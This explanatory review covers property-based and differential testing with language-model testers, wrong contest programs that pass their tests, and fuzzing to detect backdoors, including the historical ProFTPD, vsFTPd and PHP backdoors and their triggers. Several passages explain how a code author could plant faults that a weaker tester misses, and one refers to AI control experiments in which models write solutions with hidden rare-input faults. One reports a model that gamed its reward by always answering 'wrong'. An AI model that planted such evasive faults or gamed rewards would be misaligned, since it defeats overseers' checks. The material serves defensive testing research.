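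Jing and colleagues ran each of the eight models three times on every problem with each of two prompts, for a total of 4,800 attempts. In the open-ended prompt, they asked for a test that fails on the current library and would pass after a repair. In the property-testing prompt, they required Hypothesis, suggested types of property, and told the model to write at least five tests covering the documentation, without first looking for a particular bug. They later added a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8.

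| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property-testing prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | 93% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | 88% | 83% | 76% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | 87% | 79% | 68% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | 76% | 75% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | 71% | 68% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 71% | 62% | 50% |
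| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | 66% | 59% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | 69% | 56% | 42% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | 53% | 44% | 30% |

The columns for the three levels give recall with the property-testing prompt. Every model found fewer bugs as the level rose. The prompt raised recall for most models but lowered it by 8 points for Grok and 3 points for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek's drop could be due to chance.

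Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the smallest model, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. The property-testing prompt raised its recall from 31.4% to 54.3%, higher than the recall of the much stronger Opus 4.8 with the open-ended prompt. The gain shrank from 35 points at level 1 to 25 at level 2 and 15 at level 3, where the tester has to work out how several calls should fit together.

The small model found at least one bug in 76% of problems with the first prompt and 77% with the second. It found every bug in 5% of problems with the first prompt and 26% with the second. A small model can therefore often show that a library with several faults is unreliable. If the library has only one fault, the model's recall for individual bugs is the better guide, and this was 54% overall and 42% at level 3.

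Opus 4.8 had a similar weakness for a different reason. With the open-ended prompt, it typically wrote two tests and stopped once it had exposed a bug, despite a note in the prompt that there might be more than one issue and that it should cover as many as possible. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. With the property-testing prompt, it averaged 22 tests per problem, and its recall doubled.

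To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers wrote a third version that kept Hypothesis and the instruction to cover the documentation but dropped the advice on types of property, the target of five tests and the template. Opus 4.8 reached 80.8%, almost the same as with the full prompt. The researchers think the instruction to cover everything made the difference, but they had introduced Hypothesis at the same time, so they cannot separate the two effects.

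Stopping at the first bug is dangerous when a tester suspects a planted one, because whoever planted it could also leave an easier bug nearby. A model that only has to produce a failing test may report the easy bug and stop.

### Combining testers

Different configurations, each pairing one model with one prompt, missed different bugs. Jing and colleagues counted a bug as reliably found if a configuration found it in at least two of three runs. The best configuration, Sonnet 4.6 with the property-testing prompt, reliably found 317 of the 365 bugs, or 86.8%. Sonnet 4.6 with the open-ended prompt added 30 bugs, raising the total to 95.1%. Combining all 16 original configurations brought the gain to 46 bugs and the total to 99.5%, so most of the gain came from giving the same model a different prompt.

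Such combinations are affordable. The 4,800 attempts cost $2,288, or about $23 per problem for three runs of all 16 configurations. But a real tester would also have to sort through the false alarms from every configuration, and the 99.5% figure does not reflect that work.

Tests with a newer model show a similar gain. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the benchmark's problems and compared two methods. In the first, the model wrote down rules from the documentation before it opened the code. In the second, it drew its rules from the code and documentation together. The model found 321 of the bugs (88%) with the first method, 309 (85%) with the second, and 342 (94%) across both. The 88% is higher than any recall that Jing and colleagues measured, but Opus 5 had internet access and could have looked up the original libraries. Jing and colleagues blocked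 internet access in some of their later runs to prevent this.

The two methods differed more on 25 applications that AI agents had built from written product requirements. One tester started from the requirements and the other saw only the code. Together they found 169 apparent bugs, but only 70 were found by both. The tester with the requirements found another 56, many of them incorrect calculations or steps that left the application in the wrong state. The tester with only the code found the other 43, nearly half of which involved malformed or extreme inputs. Nobody knows how many bugs these applications contain, and a language model did most of the judging.

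Shukla and colleagues point out that code that consistently follows a wrong rule will pass every test derived from that code. An author who wants to hide a fault can also write comments and documentation that make the faulty behaviour look intended. A weaker tester should therefore take rules from a document that the code's author did not write, where one exists.

Two of the 365 bugs were not reliably found by any of the 16 configurations or by Opus 4.8. One was the tomlkit bug, which five of the original configurations found in one run out of three. The other was in bidict, a library for two-way dictionaries, which let a user look up values by key or keys by value. Its update function should add new entries to the existing ones, but the bug makes it discard the existing entries if the new ones come from another two-way dictionary.

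When a test passes a two-way dictionary to update, about 70% of generated inputs trigger the bidict bug. But the models seldom wrote a test that made this call, and a test that passes only ordinary dictionaries cannot trigger the bug (p = 0).

### Generators that exclude the trigger

Jing and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts from each configuration to see why the tests missed the other bugs. With the open-ended prompt, 59% of the misses came from tests with wrong expectations, and 32% from tests with a few hand-picked inputs that all fell outside the trigger region. With the property-testing prompt, wrong expectations caused only 21% of the misses, and most of the rest came from faulty generators.

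In 31% of the misses with that prompt, the test discarded the inputs that trigger the bug. Hypothesis's `assume` function discards any generated input that does not meet a condition. In one test of an HTML library, Sonnet 4.6 used it to require that two values differ, but the bug appears only when they are equal. In a test of sorted lists, Sonnet required that the item being searched for not be in the list, but the bug affects only items that are. GLM 5.1 made this mistake in 75% of its sampled misses. These filters make p zero, unlike the filter that left QuickCheck's creators with mostly short lists.

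A tester may sensibly filter out duplicates to avoid a false alarm when the documentation is unclear about them. A weaker tester will find more cases unclear and so has more reason to filter. Anyone planting a fault could exploit this by putting it among inputs that look like awkward exceptions.

Another 31% of the misses came from generators with the wrong range of values. One bug needed an integer between 32,768 and 65,535, but the model used Hypothesis's generator for integers of any size. A generator that picked every 64-bit integer equally often would land in that range about once in 560 trillion tries. Another bug affected control characters, such as tabs and line breaks, which the model's text generator left out.

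The researchers sorted the misses using fixed rules based on features of the test code, such as a call to `assume`. This method may sometimes attribute a miss to a filter that didn't cause it, so the percentages are approximate.

Sometimes a test missed a bug by chance, even though its generator could produce inputs that trigger it. One bug in galois, a library for arithmetic in finite number systems, appears only for polynomials with factors of at least three different degrees. A model's generator produced polynomials of the right kind, but only some sets of 200 included one with this structure. Jing and colleagues suggest trying 1,000 or more inputs for such bugs. If each input had a 0.5% chance of triggering the bug, the chance of finding it would rise from 63% with 200 inputs to over 99% with 1,000.

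A tester can also measure what a generator produces. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a testing tool in which language models write generators and then improve them. The tool runs each generator 10,000 times, checks that every input is valid, and calculates statistics the user chose, such as the length of a web address and whether it contains a question mark. It also records how much of the program the inputs reach. Keles used the tool on 14 real systems, including the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, and found 349 bugs.

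But the models sometimes improved the statistics without making the tests any better at finding bugs, which Keles considers an unsolved problem. The statistics also have to cover the relevant feature. For example, if a generator never splits a TOML table across separate parts of a file, counting the places where each table appears would reveal this, but measuring file length would not.

### Bug reports on real software

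Nobody has a list of all the bugs in real software, so researchers can measure only how many reports are correct. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 popular Python packages. The model read each module's code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote and ran Hypothesis tests, and decided which failures were real bugs. It produced 984 reports.

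The researchers used the model to rank the reports, dropped the lowest-ranked fifth, and reviewed a random sample of 50 from the rest. They judged 56% of the sample to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the developers. With an improved ranking, 18 of the top 21 reports were valid. The project cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug.

One bug was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution, which has only positive values, sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding errors. NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

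The equally safe-sounding rule that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday led to a false alarm. The model found years for which it did not, but the package's developers replied that the function was working as intended, because one of its options gives dates in the older Julian calendar. Before discussing the reports, even the researchers often disagreed about which were valid, so a weaker tester will probably find these decisions difficult.

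*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tried the same method with Opus 5 on ten larger programs, two from each of five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, compilers, system software, and engines that run language models. Most of these programs take input in a specific language, such as database queries or C code, so the model had to write generators for that language.

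The researchers reported 180 bugs. By the October 2026 study, developers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and had not yet decided on the other 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 had already been reported by other people, after the model's training data ended. Wrong results made up 156 of the 180 bugs, and the rest were crashes, hangs or unhandled errors.

One wrong result came from cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times on Unix systems. In its schedules, */2 in the day-of-week field means every second day starting from Sunday. A job with that entry should not run on a Monday, but the tool that lists upcoming jobs included midnight on Monday. The test caught this by comparing the list with a 92-line Python model that Opus 5 had written from the manual's rules.

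The low number of rejections depended on heavy filtering before the bugs were reported. In a separate part of the study, the researchers examined 30 of the 627 distinct failures that Opus 5's tests produced and judged only 9 to be real. For the bugs sent to developers, another model first discarded failures that looked like false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each bug they reported.

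Efforts to avoid false alarms can also hide real bugs, much as filters do in PBT-Bench. In their instructions, Maaz and colleagues favor a generator that misses some valid inputs over one that produces invalid ones. Opus 5 reported that a PyTorch function for rearranging data failed when given no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated such calls. Naziri and colleagues therefore recommend recording the inputs a model excludes. A weaker tester could use this record to find inputs that the tests never covered.

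Some documented rules are hard to check because the program does not show the behaviour they describe. For example, the cronie manual explains which lines of a schedule are settings and which are jobs, but cronie does not print how it has read a line. Opus 5 used cronie's limit of 1,000 settings to check this indirectly. It wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, so cronie would report an error only if it read that line as another setting. Few testers would think of this, and many hidden decisions have no similar indirect test.

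Fuzzers and model-written tests again found different bugs. In 12 hours on GCC and Clang, the specialised fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and another, GrayC, found 4. Opus 5's tests caused 4 crashes that neither fuzzer found. MetaMut reached more of the compilers' code, partly because Opus 5's tests covered only 30 features of each compiler. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by having a fuzzer supply the inputs and a model supply rules from the documentation.

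### Bugs chosen to be findable

The high recall on PBT-Bench is partly due to how Jing and colleagues chose the bugs. They accepted a bug only if they had a generator that exposed it within 200 inputs. A sorting function that fails when the first element is one particular 64-bit number would not qualify unless the documentation revealed the number. The 99.5% recall for all configurations combined therefore applies only to bugs known to be findable this way, and we can't use it to estimate how many bugs such tests would find in real libraries.

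The researchers made the benchmark harder by retiring or redesigning any problem in which Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 both found every bug on a single attempt. This may have lowered those two models' scores relative to the others. But it removed only problems that were too easy, and a generator based on the documentation could still reach every remaining bug.

An author trying to evade a test would select bugs in the opposite way, by running the tester's model first and choosing bugs it misses, as with a fuzzer. Sonnet 4.6 with the property-testing prompt has an average recall of 83%, but that offers little protection because the author could plant one of the 48 bugs it does not reliably find. If the tester also uses the open-ended prompt, 18 such bugs remain, and with all 16 configurations, 2 remain. Using more kinds of tester, and not revealing which, makes the author's choice harder, but a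 real author is not limited to the bugs in the benchmark.

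## Wrong programming-contest solutions that pass their tests

Programming contests supply bugs that, unlike those in PBT-Bench, nobody selected for being findable from the documentation. Contestants write short programs to solve precisely specified puzzles, and a website called an online judge runs each program on hidden test inputs. The judge accepts a program if all its outputs are correct and arrive in time. Some accepted programs are still wrong because none of the hidden inputs fell in their trigger region.

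Several features make these bugs easy to study. The problem statement sets exact limits on the input and usually allows only one right output. Many people solve the same problem, so a tester has plenty of programs to compare. A slow but obvious solution is often only a few lines long and gives reliable answers on small inputs. Some contests also reward people for finding inputs, called hacks, that break each other's programs. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems on the contest site Codeforces.

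### Accepted but wrong

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, searched for wrong programs among 20,375 accepted solutions to 106 problems on the Japanese site AtCoder. They gave an AI coding agent each problem's statement and one accepted solution, and had it write up to 50 test inputs without seeing the programs under test. Eight accepted human solutions supplied the expected outputs. One agent's inputs exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and five agents' inputs together exposed 906 (4.4%). The true share could be higher, since other inputs might expose more.

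The researchers also discarded 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs that broke the rules in the problem statement. A program may do anything on such an input, so these failures don't show that it is wrong. Without a check for illegal inputs, false alarms would have outnumbered the real finds.

Tests accept a large share of wrong programs, though these make up only a small share of all accepted programs. The problem is especially common in the public test sets that researchers use to train and evaluate language models. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran known wrong solutions through several of these sets. The figures below are for 1,000 problems where the judge compares a program's output with the expected output.

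| Test set | Wrong solutions that pass |
|---|---|
| CodeContests | 24% |
| HardTests | 21% |
| TACO | 16% |
| CodeContests+ | 14% |
| CodeContests+ with inputs aimed at particular wrong programs | 4% |

The last figure is inflated because the researchers built the extra inputs to break wrong solutions from the same collection. Still, when language models' own solutions also had to pass these inputs, the scores of five model configurations fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points, and GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash.

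Stricter tests can also reject good programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), adding generated tests cut the average share of wrong solutions that passed from 8.3% to 2.1%. But on 134 of 257 problems, the new tests rejected some solutions that had counted as correct. Some of those solutions had a bug, while others were just too slow for the larger inputs.

### A fault that needs one repeated letter

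One of the 589 programs has an unusually narrow trigger region. Its problem gives a string of 2 to 5,000 lowercase letters and asks for the length of the longest substring that occurs twice without overlapping. For "abcab", the answer is 2, because "ab" occurs twice.

For every pair of positions in the string, the program records the length of the match that ends there and keeps the largest length so far. It handles the first letter in a separate loop, which records matches but doesn't update the largest length, so for "aa" it returns 0 instead of 1.

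The program handles repeats of two or more letters correctly because they end after the string's first letter, where it does update the largest length. It also handles repeats that don't involve the first letter. It is wrong only if the first letter appears exactly once more and every other letter appears at most once. Such a string has at most 27 letters, since the alphabet has only 26.

If a generator picks a length between 2 and 5,000 and fills the string with random letters, it will pick a length of 27 or less about once in 190 tries. About 4% of those short strings trigger the fault, so p is about one in 5,000. A tester would need 15,000 strings from this generator for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

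| Inputs | Number of tests | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of 5,000 letters | any | 0 |
| Random strings of random length | 200 | 4% |
| Every string of two to four letters that uses only a and b | 28 | certain |
| "aa", chosen after reading the code | 1 | certain |

Trying every small input works well here because short strings made from two letters often repeat letters. Six of the 28 strings trigger the fault, and the tester doesn't need to understand the program. Someone who reads the code needs only one test, but has to notice a missing update in a loop that otherwise looks normal.

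For other bugs, reading the code is the only practical method of the three. Some contest programs compare long strings by calculating a short number, called a hash, from each and treating the strings as equal if their hashes are. If the hash can take a billion values, two different random strings have equal hashes about once in a billion comparisons. Shi and colleagues' tool takes the hash formula from the program, calculates hashes for a large pool of random strings, and looks for two strings with the same hash. A pool of 40,000 strings contains 800 million pairs, so a match is more likely than not. For some formulas, the tool can calculate a match directly. It then builds an input from the matching strings. Only about 0.4% of the submissions used such hashes, but the tool made all of those fail.

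*AutoCode* (2025), a system that writes contest problems and their tests, combines the three methods by testing every small input, large random inputs, and inputs designed to defeat common shortcuts.

Xie and colleagues compared random inputs with inputs designed by agents on 26,682 AtCoder submissions that the site had rejected and that at least one of their test sets also caught. With 50 inputs per problem, random generation caught 83% of these submissions, the five agents 92% to 93% each, and AtCoder's own tests 94%. The gap between random and designed inputs was much wider for subtler bugs, in 63 wrong programs that language models had written for recent Codeforces problems and that passed the sample tests. Random inputs caught 45% of these programs, the best earlier method 81%, and an agent's inputs 95%. The 63 include only programs that at least one of the compared methods exposed,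 so each method's share of all the wrong programs would be lower.

Random inputs also stop being useful sooner than the agent's. In another comparison, on 24 problems, the first random input exposed 65% as many wrong programs as all 20 did together. After the fifth input, each further random input exposed another 0.4% of the wrong programs, compared with 2.6% for each of the agent's. Random inputs for the same problem tend to resemble each other, so they keep exposing the same programs.

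### Breaking a program known to be wrong

Researchers now test language models' ability to reason about code by asking them to find inputs on which wrong solutions fail. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), an early benchmark, a model receives a problem and a wrong solution and writes code that prints an input. The model succeeds if the input is legal and the wrong solution's output differs from a correct solution's. *TestCase-Eval* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar task using problems and human solutions from Codeforces.

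Scores depend heavily on whether the model reasons before it answers. In February 2026, Shi and colleagues reported results on programs that had all passed one set of tests but failed a more rigorous one. Their system broke 65% of these programs when it used DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning switched off.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gives newer scores on two benchmarks. The hard part of UOJ-Bench contains 1,046 programs that passed the Universal Online Judge's standard tests before someone found an input that broke them. The best model broke 77% of these programs. USACO-Judge, which the researchers built, uses problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad and includes both correct and wrong programs. The table gives the share of wrong programs that each model broke with one attempt per program.

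| Model | UOJ-Bench, hard part | USACO-Judge, hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 67% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no tools | 39% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no tools | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running code | 31% | 46% |
| Arbiter (the same model after training), running code | 51% | 79% |

The last three rows suggest that running code and further training can help a weaker tester. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model, broke almost three times as many of the UOJ-Bench programs when it could run code, and training raised its score further. It then scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about 45 times as many parameters but had no tools in this comparison.

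Of the 20,000 programs in Arbiter's training data, 85% were wrong. When the researchers rewarded the model only for saying correctly whether a program was right or wrong, it learned to give the more common answer, "wrong", and almost stopped running code. They therefore gave most of the reward for finding an input that broke the program.

Finding an input that breaks a program known to be wrong is easier than deciding whether to trust a program. In one comparison of training settings, 22% of the hard USACO-Judge programs that the model accepted were wrong. In the benchmarks, the judge also checks each proposed input using a correct solution, which someone testing new code usually doesn't have.

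### TrickCatcher: repairing a program to find its bugs

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TrickCatcher, a tool for testing programs that pass their existing tests but may still be wrong. It uses a language model to write the other programs that a differential test compares with the one being tested.

The example problem gives three numbers from 1 to 10 and asks whether they are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. A wrong program checks only whether the numbers add up to 17. It passes all four existing tests, but it also answers "yes" to 5, 4 and 8. Of the 1,000 possible inputs, 72 trigger this bug, so 100 random inputs would almost certainly include one. Recognizing that "yes" is the wrong answer is harder for an automatic tool than finding such an input.

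TrickCatcher works in three steps:

1. It gives a language model the problem and the program, and asks it to repair any bug it finds. It collects several repaired versions and discards those that fail the existing tests.
2. It asks the model to write a generator that follows the input rules. When the researchers had the model write inputs directly instead, 40% of them were illegal.
3. It runs the original program and the repaired versions on each generated input. If any version disagrees with the original, the tool takes the most common of the disagreeing outputs as the right answer and reports a bug.

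The third step ignores the versions that agree with the original, because a model often copies the original bug into its repair. Suppose three of four repaired versions still add up the numbers and output "yes" for 5, 4 and 8, and the fourth outputs "no". A majority vote would select "yes", but TrickCatcher selects "no" and finds the bug. But if the original program is correct, a single bad repair can cause a false alarm.

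The researchers tested TrickCatcher on 366 wrong programs written by people and 151 written by AI. They scored it with F1, which combines recall and precision (the share of reported failures that are real). F1 is closer to the lower of the two than a simple average would be.

| Programs | TrickCatcher's F1 | Best earlier method's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, C++ | 41% | 25% |
| Human-written, Python | 42% | 36% |
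| AI-written, Python | 51% | 36% |

F1 always lies between precision and recall, so at least one of them was 41% or lower on the C++ programs. TrickCatcher therefore missed most of the bugs, raised mostly false alarms, or both. All the programs in this test were wrong, so a tester who ran the tool mainly on correct programs would see a larger share of false alarms.

Asking a model for complete tests, including the expected outputs, gave much worse results. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, reports 6.3% precision for this approach in complex cases. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reported higher precision and recall than an adapted version of TrickCatcher on 209 programs written by language models.

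### Programs that fail together

Comparing programs works best if they fail independently. Suppose three programs are each wrong on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, all three are wrong together on one input in a million. If they share the same mistake, all three are wrong on the same 1% of inputs, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. Two or more programs failed together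 on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on a few of these. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130 inputs on which two or more programs failed.

Programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong outputs. A differential test then still reports a problem, although a majority vote may not find the right answer. The test misses the error only when every program gives the same wrong output.

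Shared errors are more likely when language models write the programs, because a tester may get all the programs from one model or from models with similar training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The questions were not programming tasks, so the rate for code may differ.

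Xie and colleagues found shared errors in code too, when they compared the outputs of model-written programs with those of three accepted human solutions on 1,795 inputs. On 15 inputs (under 1%), more of the model-written programs gave the same wrong answer than gave the right one. All 15 came from two problems, where adding more programs from the same models could have made the wrong answer look more certain.

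Human-written solutions can share errors too. On one AtCoder problem, the eight human solutions that supplied the expected outputs disagreed with most of a larger group of 200. The researchers had wrongly flagged 123 accepted programs because of those eight, and they withdrew all the flags.

Some tools still choose among model-written programs by agreement. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the programs a model writes for one request as independent attempts. Their tool finds inputs with a fuzzer, groups the programs by how they behave on those inputs, and picks one from the largest group. This improved results with all four models they tried. But Silva and Perera (2026), discussing a related method in *BACE*, point out that choosing the largest group fails when that group is wrong.

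### What disagreement proves

Disagreement between a model's programs can put a lower limit on how often they are wrong. For a given programming task, Valentin and colleagues define the error E as the chance that a program from the model gives a wrong output on a generated input. They define the incoherence I as the chance that two programs, drawn separately from the model, give different outputs on the same input. They prove that E is at least I/2.

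When only one output is right, two programs that disagree can't both be correct. The chance that they disagree is therefore at most the sum of their chances of being wrong, which is 2E, where E is the average error rate. If a tester finds that pairs of programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the programs must be wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average. This holds even if the programs tend to fail together.

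The disagreement rate sets no matching upper limit on error. Suppose that on every input, 90% of the programs give the same wrong answer and 10% give the right one. Two programs picked at random disagree only if one comes from each group, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The theorem then guarantees an error of at least 9%, but the true error is 90%. If the other 10% also gave that wrong answer, no two programs would disagree.

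The theorem is about a model's programs on average. Someone checking a particular program also has to know which program is wrong when two disagree, and Deng and colleagues note that they can't tell this from the disagreement alone. This is a serious problem for a tester who is weaker than the program's author. Suppose the author's program is wrong on one input in 10,000 and the tester's own version is wrong on 5%. In 10,000 tests, about 500 disagreements would come from the tester's mistakes and one from the author's. The tester can use each disagreement to find and fix mistakes in their own version, but if they assume that the author is usually right, they will probably dismiss the one disagreement caused by the author's mistake.

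### Slow programs and small inputs

Testers can reduce both problems by making the second program as simple as possible, even if it is very slow. For the repeated-piece problem, a brute-force program can directly compare the two pieces at every pair of positions, for every length. It doesn't use the faulty program's table of matches, so it cannot fail to update the largest length in the table's first row. It is also short enough for a weaker tester to write and check.

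Xie and colleagues used brute-force programs to settle disputes. Brute force confirmed the right answer for 13 of the 15 inputs on which the model-written programs had outvoted it. The other two inputs were too large for brute force, so the researchers relied on other evidence. On another problem, a newly written reference solution was based on the same misreading of the statement as the wrong programs, and a brute-force check exposed the mistake. But even a simple program can solve the wrong problem if the person writing it misunderstands the statement.

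The brute-force program's work grows quickly with input size. It compares 95 pairs of pieces for a string of 10 letters and about ten billion for 5,000 letters. The work grows even faster for problems that require trying every subset of a list, since 20 items have about a million subsets and 60 have about 10^18. Brute force therefore cannot check for bugs that appear only on large inputs, such as a total that becomes too big for its variable after thousands of additions.

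A metamorphic test can cover some of these inputs because it needs no second program. In the repeated-piece problem, reversing a string of any length doesn't change the answer. The faulty program returns 0 for "aab" and 1 for "baa", so this test exposes the fault. The test misses the program's error on "aa", which is the same in both directions.

In experiments on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users, researchers have had models write contest solutions with hidden faults that only rare inputs trigger. Comparing a solution's output with that of a correct brute-force program on every input up to a certain size rules out wrong outputs within that size, whoever wrote the code, as long as the solution's output depends only on its input. For the repeated-piece problem, testing every string of two to five letters takes about 12 million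 runs. Each further letter multiplies the number of strings by 26, so there are about 140 trillion strings of ten letters.

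## Backdoors in FTP servers and PHP: fuzzing with a check on behaviour

A faulty contest program prints a wrong answer, so comparing it with a correct solution exposes the fault once an input triggers it. A backdoor can print the right output and still, for example, open a shell that lets whoever connects run commands on the victim's computer. Between 2010 and 2021, attackers planted backdoors that gave them this kind of control in two file servers and in the programming language PHP. Fuzzers can trigger all three, but they mostly look for crashes, which these backdoors don't cause. Two recent tools, ROSA and Lily, instead check what a program does to the computer it runs on.

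### Three planted backdoors

ProFTPD and vsFTPd are servers for FTP, an old way of transferring files. On 28 November 2010, attackers broke into the ProFTPD project's main distribution server and replaced the source code of version 1.3.3c with an altered copy. If someone sent the altered server FTP's ordinary HELP command followed by ACIDBITCHEZ, it opened a shell with full control of the machine, without asking for a password. According to CERT-Renater's *ProFTPD Compromise Report* (2010), anyone who downloaded this version from an official mirror over the next four days probably received the backdoor.

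In 2011 someone did the same to vsFTPd 2.3.4. Tenable's *CVE-2011-2523* dates the bad downloads to between 30 June and 3 July. If a username contained the smiley ":)", the server opened a shell that anyone could reach over the network. In Threatpost's *Vsftpd FTP Server Download Site Compromised*, vsFTPd's creator, Chris Evans, noted that the code was undisguised and did not notify the attacker of new installations, and he thought it might have been a prank.

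The PHP attackers were more careful. On 28 March 2021 they added a backdoor to PHP's official code repository under the name of its creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, and described the change as a typo fix. A web request can include a user-agent header, which normally names the visitor's browser. If the header started with "zerodium", the name of a company that trades in security flaws, the server would run PHP code the visitor had sent (Cimpanu, 2021, *Hackers backdoor PHP source code after internal repo hack*).

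WeLiveSecurity (2021) reports that PHP's developers noticed the change during a routine review, before any release contained it. Nikita Popov, one of the main developers, removed it. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) adds that the attackers put the backdoor back seven hours later, this time under Popov's name, and that another developer removed it.

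People found all three backdoors within days, without needing to trigger any of them. Shnurapet's *vsftpd in the news* quotes Evans's warning to users, which shows that the altered vsFTPd file failed a check of its digital signature. But a signature only shows whether a file changed after its author signed it, so the check would have passed if Evans had written the backdoor.

Some triggers are much rarer than others. A generator that builds usernames from eight random printable characters produces ":)" about once in 1,300 tries, so 4,000 usernames would probably be enough to open the shell. The same generator would produce "zerodium" about once in 7 quadrillion tries. An ordinary property-based test could therefore find the vsFTPd backdoor, provided it can detect the shell.

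### Why the fuzzer stays silent

A username containing ":)" triggers the backdoor's code for the first time, so a coverage-guided fuzzer such as AFL++ saves that input. Input matching also lets the fuzzer find longer triggers such as "zerodium".

By the end of an eight-hour run, however, AFL++ has saved an average of 1,890 inputs for vsFTPd and 11,631 for PHP. The input that opens a shell is among them, but nothing distinguishes it from the rest because it doesn't cause a crash. Someone could search the saved inputs or the code by hand, but Marcozzi, Kokkonis and Zacchiroli describe such work in *Finding backdoors with fuzzing* as so painful that almost nobody does it.

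A tester could write a rule that forbids the payload. An FTP server should not normally start a shell for someone who has not logged in, and a test of this rule would have caught both FTP backdoors. But the tester has to guess the payload in advance, and each program needs its own rules, since some programs run commands as part of their job. For example, the Unix tool sudo lets an authorised user run a command as somebody else.

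### Comparing each input with its nearest neighbour

A program must make a request to the operating system, called a system call, to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses these calls to detect backdoors without a rule for each program.

The paper's example is a version of sudo that accepts the password "let_me_in" from everyone. Sudo prints an error message for any other wrong password, but for "let_me_in" it starts a new process and runs the command, which requires different system calls. A tester can therefore fuzz sudo with only wrong passwords and look for one that produces unusual calls. This is a metamorphic test because it relies on two inputs of the same kind having similar effects.

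The difficulty is deciding which inputs are of the same kind. Passwords are only one part of sudo's input, which also includes two users, a command and many options, and listing every combination by hand would take far too long. ROSA instead assumes that two inputs are of the same kind if they take similar paths through the code. It works as follows:

1. It fuzzes the program for a short time, usually one minute, and stores the inputs that take different combinations of jumps between blocks of code. These represent the program's normal behaviour.
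2. It fuzzes the program again, this time for hours. For each new input, it finds the stored input whose jumps are most similar.
3. It compares the types of system call that the two inputs cause. If they differ, it reports the new input as suspicious.
4. It discards a report if an earlier one had the same difference from the same stored input, which cuts the number of reports by a factor of about ten.
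5. A person reruns both inputs with a tool that prints the calls that differ, and decides whether the program did something it shouldn't.

Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a program that has four possible jumps and three types of system call: read, kill (which sends a signal to a process) and open (which opens a file). In the table, 1 means the input caused the jump or call, and 0 means it didn't.

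| Input | Jump 1 | Jump 2 | Jump 3 | Jump 4 | read | kill | open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stored input A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stored input B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ROSA counts the jumps on which two inputs differ, called the Hamming distance. The new input differs from A on jumps 2 and 4, a distance of 2, and from B on jumps 1, 3 and 4, a distance of 3. A is closer, so ROSA compares the new input's calls with A's. Both inputs make the program open a file, but only the new one makes it read data, so the distance between their calls is 1. ROSA reports the new input, as it does whenever this distance is above zero. If A and B had been equally close, ROSA would have reported the new input only if its calls differed from both.

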